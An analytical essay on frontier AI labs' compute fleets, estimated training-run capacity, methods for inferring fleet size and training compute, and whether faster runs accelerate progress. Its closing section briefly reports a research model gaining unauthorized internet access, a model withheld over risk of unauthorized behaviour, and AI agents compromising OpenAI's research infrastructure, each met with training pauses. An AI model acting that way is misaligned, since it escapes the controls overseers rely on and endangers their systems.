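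As OpenAI's user base grew, serving it took a larger share of the company's compute. Anthropic seems to have done the opposite. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, appeared on October 26. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that compute and infrastructure cost the company $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026. Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that most of that went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers.

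Anthropic therefore spent more than $4.5 billion on research compute in six months, more than in all of 2025. The fall in the customers' share, from about 40% to under a third, is less certain, because the 2025 figure is an outside estimate and may use different categories. But it is striking that the share did not rise even though revenue for those six months was $16.3 billion, more than three and a half times the total for 2025.

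Spending has kept rising since then. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a November 2026 Epoch analysis by Josh You, puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter alone, up from $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold a year. Each dollar also buys more computation than it did a year earlier, so the number of operations has probably grown faster than spending at both companies.

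A breakdown of compute between research and customers doesn't show how much research compute went to final runs. More detail may become available because Anthropic now wants to make compute allocation one of three regular public measurements of AI development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a first set of figures and a plan to let outside evaluators monitor them.

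### A monthly budget

The formula for training time can also give the number of runs a lab could complete in a month:

runs per month = chips × peak speed per chip × share for research × utilization × seconds per month ÷ FLOP per run

At 16-bit precision and one-third utilization, one H100 performs about 8.5e20 operations in 30 days, so a GPT-4-scale run takes about 24,600 H100s for a month. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2023, equivalent to 103,000 H100s, could have completed about four such runs a month if none of it had been used to serve users. By the end of 2025 the fleet had grown to 1.74 million H100-equivalents (with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million), enough for about 70 runs a month on the same basis.

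The number of large experiments a lab can run changes if "large" means the size of the largest training run at the time. GPT-4 can serve as that unit for 2023, and Grok 4, at 5e26 FLOP, is the unit for the end of 2025. Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, falls between them at an estimated 4.6e26 FLOP.

| End of | OpenAI's fleet in H100-equivalents | GPT-4-scale runs a month | Size of the frontier run in FLOP | Frontier-scale runs a month |
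|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 103,000 | 4 | 2.1e25 | 4 |
| 2024 | 386,000 | 16 | 4.6e26 | 0.7 |
| 2025 | 1,743,000 | 71 | 5e26 | 3 |

Between 2023 and 2025, the number of GPT-4-scale runs that OpenAI's fleet could complete in a month grew 17-fold, in line with the size of the fleet. The number of frontier-scale runs it could complete fell from about four a month to three, because the largest run had grown 24-fold. These figures depend on which 2023 run counts as the frontier. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023, probably took about 5e25 FLOP, and OpenAI's fleet could have completed fewer than two runs of that size a month. If Gemini 1.0 Ultra is used as the 2023 frontier, the number of frontier-scale runs rose slightly by 2025 but was still very small.

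The low point at the end of 2024 shows how strongly the timing of a few huge runs affects the result. Grok 3 was about nine times as large as Gemini 1.0 Ultra, but Grok 4 was barely larger than Grok 3, so OpenAI's growing fleet had a year to catch up.

At the end of 2025, half of OpenAI's chips were serving users, which left enough for about 35 GPT-4-scale runs or 1.5 frontier-scale runs a month. By the same method, Anthropic, with an estimated 1.19 million H100-equivalents and 60% of them used for research, could do about 29 GPT-4-scale runs or 1.2 frontier-scale runs a month. If experiments leave chips idle more often and average only 20% utilization, OpenAI's totals drop to about 21 GPT-4-scale runs or 0.9 frontier-scale runs. Training at 8 bits could roughly double the counts for both sizes of run.

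None of these budgets leaves anything for small experiments or data generation, so a lab would never use its compute this way. More realistically, OpenAI in late 2025 might give a quarter of its research compute, about 218,000 H100-equivalents, to one frontier-scale run lasting 80 days. In that time, the rest of the compute could complete about 70 GPT-4-scale runs, or 7,000 runs a hundredth of that size.

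A lab with this budget can do one full-size training run every few months. If the run fails or the training recipe turns out to be poor, a second try takes another 80 days or requires chips from all the lab's other work. At GPT-4's size, the lab can run dozens of tests, including repeats to check whether a difference between two recipes is due to chance.

In 2023, a GPT-4-scale run was a major commitment for OpenAI. By the end of 2025, it was a test run, one twenty-fourth the size of a frontier run such as Grok 4's. But OpenAI's capacity for test runs at that fraction of frontier size had not grown. At the end of 2023, its fleet could have completed about 100 runs a month at one twenty-fourth of GPT-4's size, and two years later it could complete about 70 a month at one twenty-fourth of Grok 4's.

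The smaller tests are more useful if their results also hold for larger models. If a method that works at 2e25 FLOP also works at 5e26 FLOP, the lab can settle most questions at the smaller size. But some problems may appear only at full size, and the compute needed to find them is about as scarce as it was in 2023.

The number of fixed-size tests a lab can run grows as fast as its research fleet, but the number of frontier-scale tests grows only if the fleet grows faster than the largest training run. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If its fleet grew fourfold again, as it did in both 2024 and 2025, the same rough reasoning suggests that by the end of 2026 it could complete about 280 GPT-4-scale runs a month, or about 12 of Grok 4's size. If the largest run also grew fivefold, it could complete only two or three a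 month at the new frontier. Labs can run more full-size tests by limiting the size of their largest runs, as seems to have happened between Grok 3 and Grok 4.

### Possible runs and known models

Labs have disclosed far fewer large models than their chips could have trained. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 1e25 FLOP to train, about half of GPT-4's training compute. It could not rule out that another 22 had also reached that threshold. Eight of the 33 came from OpenAI, whose chips could have completed twice that many GPT-4-scale runs in one month at the end of 2024.

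The gap for 2024 is largely explicable. If OpenAI's fleet grew steadily over the year and averaged one-third utilization, its compute breaks down as follows:

| | Amount, in GPT-4-scale runs |
|---|---|
| All of OpenAI's compute | 106 |
| Research compute | 78 |
| Final runs of released models | 14 |

Epoch's list includes five models from the matching period: GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, the reasoning models o1 and o3, and the video generator Sora. GPT-4.5 probably took as much compute as ten GPT-4-scale runs. OpenAI probably built o1 and o3 on GPT-4o without pretraining a new model for either. The largest drop in the table, from 78 to 14, is the compute used for experiments, data generation and unreleased models. Some of the experiments may have exceeded 1e25 FLOP, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many did.

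Even fewer known models were trained with more than 1e26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified Grok 3 as the first. The only other one on the list of 33 is Claude Opus 4, with a speculative estimate of 1.5e26 FLOP. GPT-4.5 probably also exceeds 1e26 FLOP, although the list gives a lower figure for it.

In May 2025, Epoch projected that about 10 models would be above 1e26 FLOP by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Its cautious and aggressive scenarios gave about 10 and 80 for 2027. The hardware allows many more runs than this. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. With half of them on research, the five labs could complete about 26 runs of 1e26 FLOP a month even without further growth. That is over 300 a year, compared with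 about 20 new models above 1e26 FLOP during 2026 in Epoch's middle projection.

Epoch derived its projection from the record of published models, in which a typical year has only three with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. It doesn't try to count everything a lab could train, and several kinds of large run are missing from it by design:

- A model has to be publicly known, so experiments and abandoned models don't count.
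- Models that share a pretraining run count once. DeepSeek-R1, for example, is a version of DeepSeek-V3 with more post-training, and the two make one entry.
- A model has to be notable, for instance because it was highly cited, widely used or the best of its time. Epoch knew of at least 324 models above 1e23 FLOP but considered only 156 of them notable.
- Epoch has to be able to estimate the model's training compute, which is difficult when the developer publishes nothing about it.

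The notability rule removes few models near the frontier, where nearly every released model is notable, but secrecy is most common there. Eight of the 33 models on Epoch's list of models above 1e25 FLOP have no numerical compute estimate, including GPT-4.1, o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch included them because of their performance and their developers' resources.

For many of the others, Epoch inferred training compute from the model's scores on standard tests. When it tested this method on models of known size, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 times too high. Errors this large can easily put a model on the wrong side of 1e25 FLOP, so the count of 33 could be off by several in either direction. That uncertainty is small compared with the number of large runs that labs could have done without telling anyone.

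## How far can computing power be compared between labs?

Outside estimates of a lab's computing power are usually accurate to within a factor of about 1.6. At the end of 2025, they were precise enough to show a difference between OpenAI and SpaceXAI, but not between OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The estimates measure chips by peak speed, which only roughly indicates how much training the chips can do. They are also a poor guide to the size of a lab's largest training run or the quality of its models.

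### Five fleets at the end of 2025

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of the computing power that five leading labs used in December 2025 for research, training and serving users.

| Lab | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
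| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Most of the intervals overlap, but they still support some rankings. The next table gives the rough chance that one lab had a larger fleet than another, assuming that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| Ranking | Chance |
|---|---|
| OpenAI above Google DeepMind | 62% |
| Anthropic above Meta | 68% |
| Google DeepMind above Anthropic | 79% |
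| OpenAI above Anthropic | 92% |
| Meta above SpaceXAI | 94% |
| OpenAI above Meta | 95% |

OpenAI is therefore only slightly more likely than not to have had more computing power than DeepMind. Epoch calls OpenAI's lead over Anthropic almost certain, a stronger conclusion than the table alone supports, partly because OpenAI had raised about 50% more money. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic also share some errors. If Epoch has misjudged how much power an Nvidia server draws, both estimates are off in the same direction and the ranking stays the same.

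Epoch's methods page gives a slightly higher figure for SpaceXAI, 635,000, because it factors in a one-in-three chance that part of a second cluster at Colossus 2 was already running. SpaceXAI still ranks fifth with the higher figure.

### From 1.9 gigawatts to a number of chips

OpenAI is the only one of the five labs that has disclosed its capacity over several years. It reported that capacity as electrical power, with 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert power into chips, Epoch AI has to estimate what the 1.9 gigawatts covers, how much power each chip needs and which chips OpenAI rents.

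OpenAI did not specify whether it meant IT power, which covers only the computing equipment, or facility power, which also includes cooling and other overhead and can be 1.1 to 1.7 times as high. Epoch estimates a 90% chance that OpenAI meant IT power, partly because the fleet would otherwise be surprisingly small, at about 1.3 million H100-equivalents if overhead were 30%. Epoch also allows up to 50 megawatts for rounding and a little more for other errors, and its median estimate is 1,950 megawatts of IT power.

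An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, but the server's other processors, memory and network equipment also use power, and each chip's share has to be counted. Epoch uses 1,453 watts for each H100 and 2,090 for each GB200. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* gives about 1,370 watts for an H100, even with a share of the cooling, which would make the estimated fleet slightly larger. Dividing total power by the chip's 700 watts alone would roughly double the estimated number of chips.

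OpenAI rents most of its chips on multi-year contracts. Epoch therefore assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year had the same mix of types as Nvidia's sales, with a delay of about three months. This gives roughly three chips of the H100's generation for every two of the newer Blackwell generation by the end of 2025. With that mix, 1,950 megawatts could run about 680,000 of the older chips and 460,000 of the newer ones, which together equal 1.84 million H100s in computing power. Epoch's median of 1.74 million is a little lower, probably because OpenAI still had some A100s, which provide less computing power per watt.

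A fleet's computing power depends heavily on its mix of chips. With the same electrical power, a fleet of only H100s would have 1.34 million H100-equivalents, and one of only GB200s would have 2.36 million.

Epoch's second method uses OpenAI's reported cloud bills, which were $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. If spending grew steadily, it reached a yearly rate of about $24 billion by the end of 2025. Epoch divides that rate by the rental prices of the time and gets 1.64 million H100-equivalents, only 6% below the estimate from power. This implies a price of about $1.70 per H100-equivalent per hour. At $1.50, the estimate would be 1.86 million, and at $2.00 it would be 1.40 million.

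The two methods use different data, so their agreement is good evidence, but it is weaker than it looks because the spending method's wide interval (1.14 to 2.41 million) would have included many other estimates. For the end of 2024, the spending method gives 506,000, about a third more than the 384,000 from the power method.

### A rival's figure for Anthropic

Anthropic has not published its capacity. Epoch's estimate is based mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Because this source is weaker, Epoch gives a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts.

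Anthropic uses Nvidia chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Epoch assumes that Trainium2 chips accounted for about half of the power. A megawatt of Trainium2 provides around 754 H100-equivalents, and a megawatt of the other chips around 977. The weighted average is 865 per megawatt, so 1,377 megawatts provides 1.19 million H100-equivalents. An error in the Trainium2 share would not change this much, since raising the share from 20% to 80% lowers the total only from 1.30 to 1.11 million.

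A bigger worry is whether the memo's figure for Anthropic is accurate. OpenAI had a motive to understate a competitor's computing power, but reports of Anthropic's spending suggest that the memo overstates it. In 2025 Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing, 42% of OpenAI's bill, while the memo gives it about three-quarters of OpenAI's computing power. If Anthropic's spending grew steadily, it could have paid for 1.19 million H100-equivalents in December only if each cost about $1.03 an hour, compared with the $1.70 implied for OpenAI. The spending and computing power figures could still both be right, because Trainium chips and TPUs are cheaper than Nvidia's and Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year.

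Data centers offer some independent evidence. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to 470,000 H100s, and Anthropic was its main or only user. An Amazon site in Mississippi with another 200,000 H100-equivalents probably served Anthropic too. The remaining half million H100-equivalents would have to come from the Nvidia chips, TPUs and other Trainium chips that Anthropic rented, which is plausible, but nobody has counted those chips.

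### What has changed in 2026

Epoch has not published estimates of the labs' fleets for 2026, but Anthropic has probably narrowed OpenAI's lead since December 2025. In May it agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and the Indiana campus grew by about 200,000 in the first half of the year. These additions would bring Anthropic's fleet to about 1.67 million, close to OpenAI's in December, without counting Anthropic's share of Colossus 2.

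Spending has converged as well. At the third-quarter rate that Josh You reports, Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year, compared with the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI planned for 2026. This comparison understates the gap a little, since OpenAI's spending presumably rose during the year.

The price of computing power also varies between deals. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, starting in October 2026. If these are Blackwell chips, as Epoch presumes, the price is about $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour, more than twice what OpenAI seems to have paid in 2025. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, which Epoch suspects includes a large premium. Anthropic's computing power has therefore probably grown more slowly than its spending on it.

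Future commitments are an even weaker guide to current capacity. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, reports that Anthropic expects to spend more than $895 billion, mostly on infrastructure. About half of that spending falls after 2030.

### Whose chips count?

Comparing two labs' computing power requires deciding which chips to count for each. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but DeepMind used only about a third of that.

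To reach DeepMind's figure, Epoch first estimates that 69% of Google's chips were already running. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's AI computing goes to its cloud business. Epoch assigns 35% of that half to DeepMind because Google Cloud also sells access to DeepMind's Gemini models. It assigns DeepMind 57% of the other half, for an overall share of 46%. Only the split between cloud and other uses comes from Google, and Epoch admits that the rest involves "significant guesswork". SemiAnalysis has estimated that DeepMind's training and research alone take about 40% of Google's computing, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch's split.

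Meta's figures pose a similar problem, because the company also uses AI chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see. Epoch estimates that about 1.72 million of Meta's H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, and that its AI lab used between 33% and 80% of them. Based on that range alone, the lab could have been using anywhere from 570,000 to 1.38 million H100-equivalents.

Comparisons between labs can be wrong if they credit rented computing power to its owner instead of the lab renting it. For example, counting Colossus 1, which Anthropic now rents, as SpaceXAI's overstates SpaceXAI's fleet by 280,000 H100-equivalents and understates Anthropic's by the same amount, so the gap between them is off by 560,000.

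Cloud companies also run the labs' models for their own customers. Epoch counts this capacity for Anthropic, which pays for the chips, but not for OpenAI, which in 2025 received only a share of Microsoft's revenue. By Epoch's count, OpenAI had 46% more computing capacity than Anthropic. Excluding the cloud companies' capacity, which makes up about 10% of Anthropic's total, raises that lead to 63%. Including it for both labs instead could add another 25% to OpenAI's total and raise the lead to as much as 83%.

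Chips also take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts worldwide sales up to the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. About 16 million of them were running by then if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. CoreWeave's installation time fell from about three months in early 2025 to weeks by the end of the year, but overheating racks delayed many GB200s for months. The delay matters most for Google and Meta, because Epoch's estimates for both start from chip purchases.

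Finally, labs differ in how much of their total computing power is at their biggest site. At the end of 2025, the two Colossus sites in Memphis held about 90% of SpaceXAI's computing power. New Carlisle held about 40% of Anthropic's, while Fairwater Atlanta, then a recent record holder, would have been only about a fifth of OpenAI's. Ranking labs by their biggest site therefore makes SpaceXAI look much stronger than ranking them by total computing power does.

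### What the H100-equivalent leaves out

Even a perfect count of H100-equivalents would compare only peak 8-bit speeds. A lab that trains at 16 bits may get as little as half as much computing power from the same chips as one that trains at 8 bits. The unit also leaves out the 4-bit mode of newer chips, which the H100 lacks.

Memory and the links between chips can matter more than precision. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists the H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, readable at 3.35 terabytes per second. An H100 can exchange data with the seven other chips in its group at 450 gigabytes per second, but with chips outside the group at only 50 gigabytes per second. In Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks, the fast links connect 72 chips.

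Such differences have a large effect on inference, the running of a finished model to produce answers. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that accounts for memory and links as well as arithmetic. According to a summary of the results in Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 for AI agents that carry out long tasks, although it does only 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second. Links explain part of the gain, since a chip of the same generation has 1.9 times the capacity in a group of 72 that it has in a group of eight.

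On Epoch's index, a fleet of 400,000 GB300s could run ten times as many agents as a fleet of a million H100s, even though both count as a million H100-equivalents. Across the industry, inference capacity is also growing faster than computing power. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compares that growth with a 2.6-fold increase in 8-bit computing power.

These factors do not apply to pretraining, where chips spend most of their time on large blocks of arithmetic, so peak speed is a better guide to performance. Reinforcement learning is in between, since the model has to generate long answers before it can learn from them. A lab with newer chips could therefore have a much larger advantage in post-training than its H100-equivalents suggest.

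The unit also assumes that every type of chip reaches the same utilization. Most public utilization figures are for Nvidia chips, and few cover recent runs on TPUs or Trainium. If Anthropic reached 40% on its other chips but only 30% on Trainium2, its fleet would do as much training as 1.06 million H100-equivalents at 40%, not 1.19 million. The difference is modest but large enough to matter in a comparison with Meta.

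### Huawei's data center in Horinger

The uncertainty is greater for Chinese chips. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) used satellite images of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia to identify four buildings with enough cooling equipment for AI servers, with room for 286 megawatts of IT power. Water vapor above one cooling tower and blurred fans on others suggested that three of the buildings were in use.

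Cottier and Bye then estimated which chips Huawei could have installed, assuming a delay of four months after sale. They arrived at 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each worth about 0.76 H100s, and 8,000 older chips. The total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centers. It had about 7% of Colossus 2's computing power when Cottier and Bye compared them, and the latest expansion of Colossus 2 has reduced that to between 5% and 6%. Horinger also has less computing power per megawatt. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the working part of the site has 170 megawatts of IT power, which gives about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 1,200 for Nvidia's GB200s.

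At one-third utilization, 81,000 H100-equivalents could complete about three GPT-4-scale runs a month, but Huawei's chips may not reach that utilization. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable", and predicts that Chinese developers will keep training on Western chips when they can get them. At 20% utilization, Horinger could complete about two runs a month. Huawei is trying to improve the software (Somala and Bye, 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*), so utilization may rise.

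### Inferring the size of secret training runs

Fleet estimates are based on buildings, electricity and money, which are more direct evidence than is available for the computing power used to train many closed models. For these models, the developer has published neither the number of parameters and tokens nor the hardware and training time, so Epoch AI estimates the computing power from the model's scores on benchmarks, or standard tests.

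For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of models with known training compute. It then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the closed model's score, and takes the median across the available benchmarks. Because methods improve over time, Epoch fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

The method's estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. For the Chinese model Qwen2.5 72B, the estimate was too high, at 1.5e25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9e24. For Llama 3.1 405B it was too low, at 2.6e25 instead of 3.8e25.

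Sometimes a developer's statement about cost offers a second check on a compute estimate. Epoch estimates from benchmarks that Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6e25 FLOP to train. At one-third utilization and $2 per H100-hour, that much computing would cost about $61 million. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the model cost "a few $10M's to train", which roughly fits.

Estimating training compute from benchmark scores doesn't work for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3. These models use extra computation while answering, so a high score no longer shows how much went into training. Better training methods also lead to overestimates for newer models, and Epoch declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's training compute for this reason. Training a model on a stronger model's answers should cause the same error.

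Compute estimates inferred from benchmark scores cannot be used to test whether larger runs produce better models, because they are based on the assumption that they do. A chart of benchmark scores against these estimates will show that link whether or not it holds for the models in question.

### A larger fleet, a larger run and a better model

xAI did the largest known training run, for Grok 4, despite having the smallest chip fleet of the five labs. At the end of 2024 it had about 203,000 H100-equivalents, while OpenAI had 386,000. Training Grok 4 would have taken xAI's entire fleet 50 days and OpenAI's 27. OpenAI could have done a run of that size more easily, but it used its chips for other research and for its customers.

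Meta also had far more computing power than it used for a single model. By late 2024 it had a cluster of 100,000 H100s for AI research. The largest training run it disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000. That run took an estimated 5.2e25 FLOP, about a tenth as much as Grok 4, and Meta never released the model.

The biggest run doesn't guarantee the best model either, as OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 showed. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record on Epoch's combined index of benchmark scores, although Anthropic probably had only the third-largest fleet in December 2025. Anthropic has since added a lot of capacity, so this is weak evidence that fleet size doesn't matter, but it does show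 that one year's ranking of fleets is a poor basis for predicting the next year's best model.

### How labs with less computing power keep up

The gap in computing power between the five big labs and most others is much larger than the differences among the five. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Yet Chinese labs and developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, have stayed fairly close to the frontier. *Keeping up with the GPTs* considers three ways they might do this. Each brings them closer to the frontier only if it helps poorer labs more than richer ones.

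Labs with fewer chips might invent better methods. The shortage gives them more reason to be efficient, and a failed experiment costs less on a small run. DeepSeek has produced several influential ideas this way. But richer labs can test more ideas, and they can test them on larger models. They also pay more. OpenAI and Anthropic offer junior researchers about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch concludes that richer labs probably have the advantage in inventing methods. Magic's fiftyfold saving on text prediction, described earlier, suggests that a small company can sometimes get far ahead on efficiency, at least for one kind of task.

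Reproducing an advance takes fewer resources than making it first. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4e24 FLOP, a tenth of a very speculative estimate for o1. But the richer labs read DeepSeek's papers too, so they can also copy its ideas. A follower also needs time to train its own version, and if that takes three months, the leader has made further progress by the time it is finished. Faster clusters shorten the training, but not the time it takes to work out what the leader did.

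The most promising shortcut is to train on a stronger model's outputs, often called distillation. DeepSeek did this with R1 and several smaller Qwen models:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME (competition math) | MATH (easier math problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
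| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The distilled 7-billion-parameter model kept 95% of R1's score on MATH but only 69% of its score on GPQA, so how well distillation works can depend heavily on the test. Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that across a broad range of abilities, distillation cuts the computation a lab needs by several times, but not by ten times.

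Distillation doesn't take much data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But a lab still has to do its own reinforcement learning to build a strong reasoning model, and it can't distill models that their owners keep private.

The lag between open and closed models allows a rough test of Epoch's guess. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months since January, slightly more than in October 2025. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, the combined growth is 15-fold a year, and a lab with a tenfold disadvantage would be about ten months behind. A four-month lag implies a disadvantage of only about 2.5-fold, so the labs behind the open models would have made up the remaining factor of four by other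 means.

This fits Epoch's guess of a several-fold saving, but the comparison is rough. Not every developer of open models has a tenth of the leaders' computing power, and models trained on another model's answers may do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use.

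## Do faster and more numerous runs speed up AI progress?

Faster training runs almost certainly speed up AI progress, but by much less than the runs have sped up. Shorter runs give researchers results sooner and let them test more ideas. But training is only part of developing a model, and economists' best estimates differ on whether clever researchers can make up for a shortage of large experiments. AI capabilities started to improve faster around 2024, but labs also changed their training methods around then, so the improvement can't be credited to faster hardware alone.

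### Why faster runs should help

Suppose a research team spends four days setting up each experiment and studying the result, and the run takes 30 days. If every experiment builds on the one before, the team can complete about 11 a year. If the run takes 3 days, the team can complete 52. Runs that are ten times as fast therefore allow nearly five times as many experiments.

The gains can compound. If each experiment makes training 2% more efficient, 11 experiments make it 1.24 times as efficient and 52 make it 2.8 times as efficient. This assumes the team never runs out of good ideas.

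Faster hardware also lets labs test ideas on larger models, where the results are more likely to carry over to the final run. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, an economics paper on AI research, count a lab's useful experiments as

frontier experiments = x × research compute ÷ training compute

The factor x depends on how well small tests predict full-size results. If researchers can trust only full-size tests, x is 1. If they can learn just as much from a test at a thousandth of full size, x is 1,000, and they can run 1,000 times as many useful experiments on the same chips. Making small tests more reliable, as Magic did with its rules for adjusting the settings of larger models, therefore increases the number of useful experiments just as buying more chips would.

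Short runs also reduce the time lost to failure. If engineers discover a fatal mistake halfway through a 90-day run, they have lost 45 days. On a cluster that finishes the same run in three days, they lose a day and a half. Both failures waste the same amount of computation, but a lab that can try again next week can take a chance on a riskier design.

### Why the effect may be small

Researchers tend to try their most promising ideas first, so extra experiments go to weaker ones. Teams working in parallel may also discover the same improvement twice. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents an economic model of AI research with a "stepping-on-toes" parameter for this duplication. When the parameter is below 1, doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of progress. At 0.5, ten times the effort makes progress only about 3.2 times as fast.

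A more serious objection is that the benefits of some ideas may appear only at frontier scale. OpenAI's capacity for GPT-4-scale runs grew 17-fold in two years, but its capacity for frontier-scale runs hardly changed. If the largest experiments are the main source of progress, most of that growth did little to speed progress up.

Labs also need people and data, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) discusses as possible bottlenecks alongside computing power for experiments, training and running AI systems that do research. A faster cluster eases only the computing bottlenecks. If researchers already have more results than they can interpret, finishing the next run sooner helps them little.

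Some data may also take time to collect because it has to come from the outside world. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra suggests watching how well training on games and simulations carries over to messier tasks, such as booking flights. The better it carries over, the more labs can use extra computing power to generate useful experience instead of waiting for results from real customers.

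These objections probably matter more for some kinds of research than for others. A new rule for updating parameters is easy to test on small models, and a computer can run the test overnight. An agent meant to manage a month-long project is much harder to evaluate, and testing it on a full project takes a month however fast the chips are.

### The rest of the development cycle

Even if pretraining took no time at all, a lab would still have to prepare the run, post-train the model, test its safety and release it. The lengths of the steps in this example are invented, but they show how much the other work matters:

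| Step | With a 3-month run | With a 3-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation: design, data and small tests | 4 months | 4 months |
| Pretraining | 3 months | 0.1 months |
| Post-training | 2 months | 2 months |
| Safety testing | 2 months | 2 months |
| Release | 1 month | 1 month |
| Total | 12 months | 9.1 months |

Pretraining is 30 times as fast, but the cycle is only 24% shorter, so the lab can release about 1.3 models a year instead of one. Speeding up pretraining further could not bring the cycle below nine months.

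This may understate the benefit, because preparation and post-training also include many runs. If faster hardware halved those steps too, the cycle would shrink to 6.1 months, about half its original length.

It may also overstate the benefit, because labs can work on several models at once. While one team tests a finished model, another can prepare the next. The time between releases then depends on the slowest step, which in this example is the four months of preparation. Cutting pretraining from three months to three days would make each model more up to date at release, but the lab would still release one every four months.

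Safety work has already delayed OpenAI more than once. From September 20 to October 1, 2026, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the controls the company now uses. As training gets faster, such interruptions take up a larger share of the schedule. An 11-day pause lengthens a 90-day run by 12%, but it extends a three-day run to two weeks.

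In the same month, OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorized behavior. Faster training could not have got GPT-6.1 Astra through its safety tests. It may have helped OpenAI prepare a replacement, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out about seven weeks later, but OpenAI has not said how much of that time it spent on training.

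A lab that pauses training on some models can use the chips for others. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company discovered in July that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, then restricted work on its Astra model further on August 7. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but use for other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

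Those percentages imply that the other models had been using about three times as much computing power as Astra, and that the total fell by only about 2%. The restrictions slowed work on one class of model, but OpenAI kept experimenting at nearly the same rate.

### How far can researchers replace experiments?

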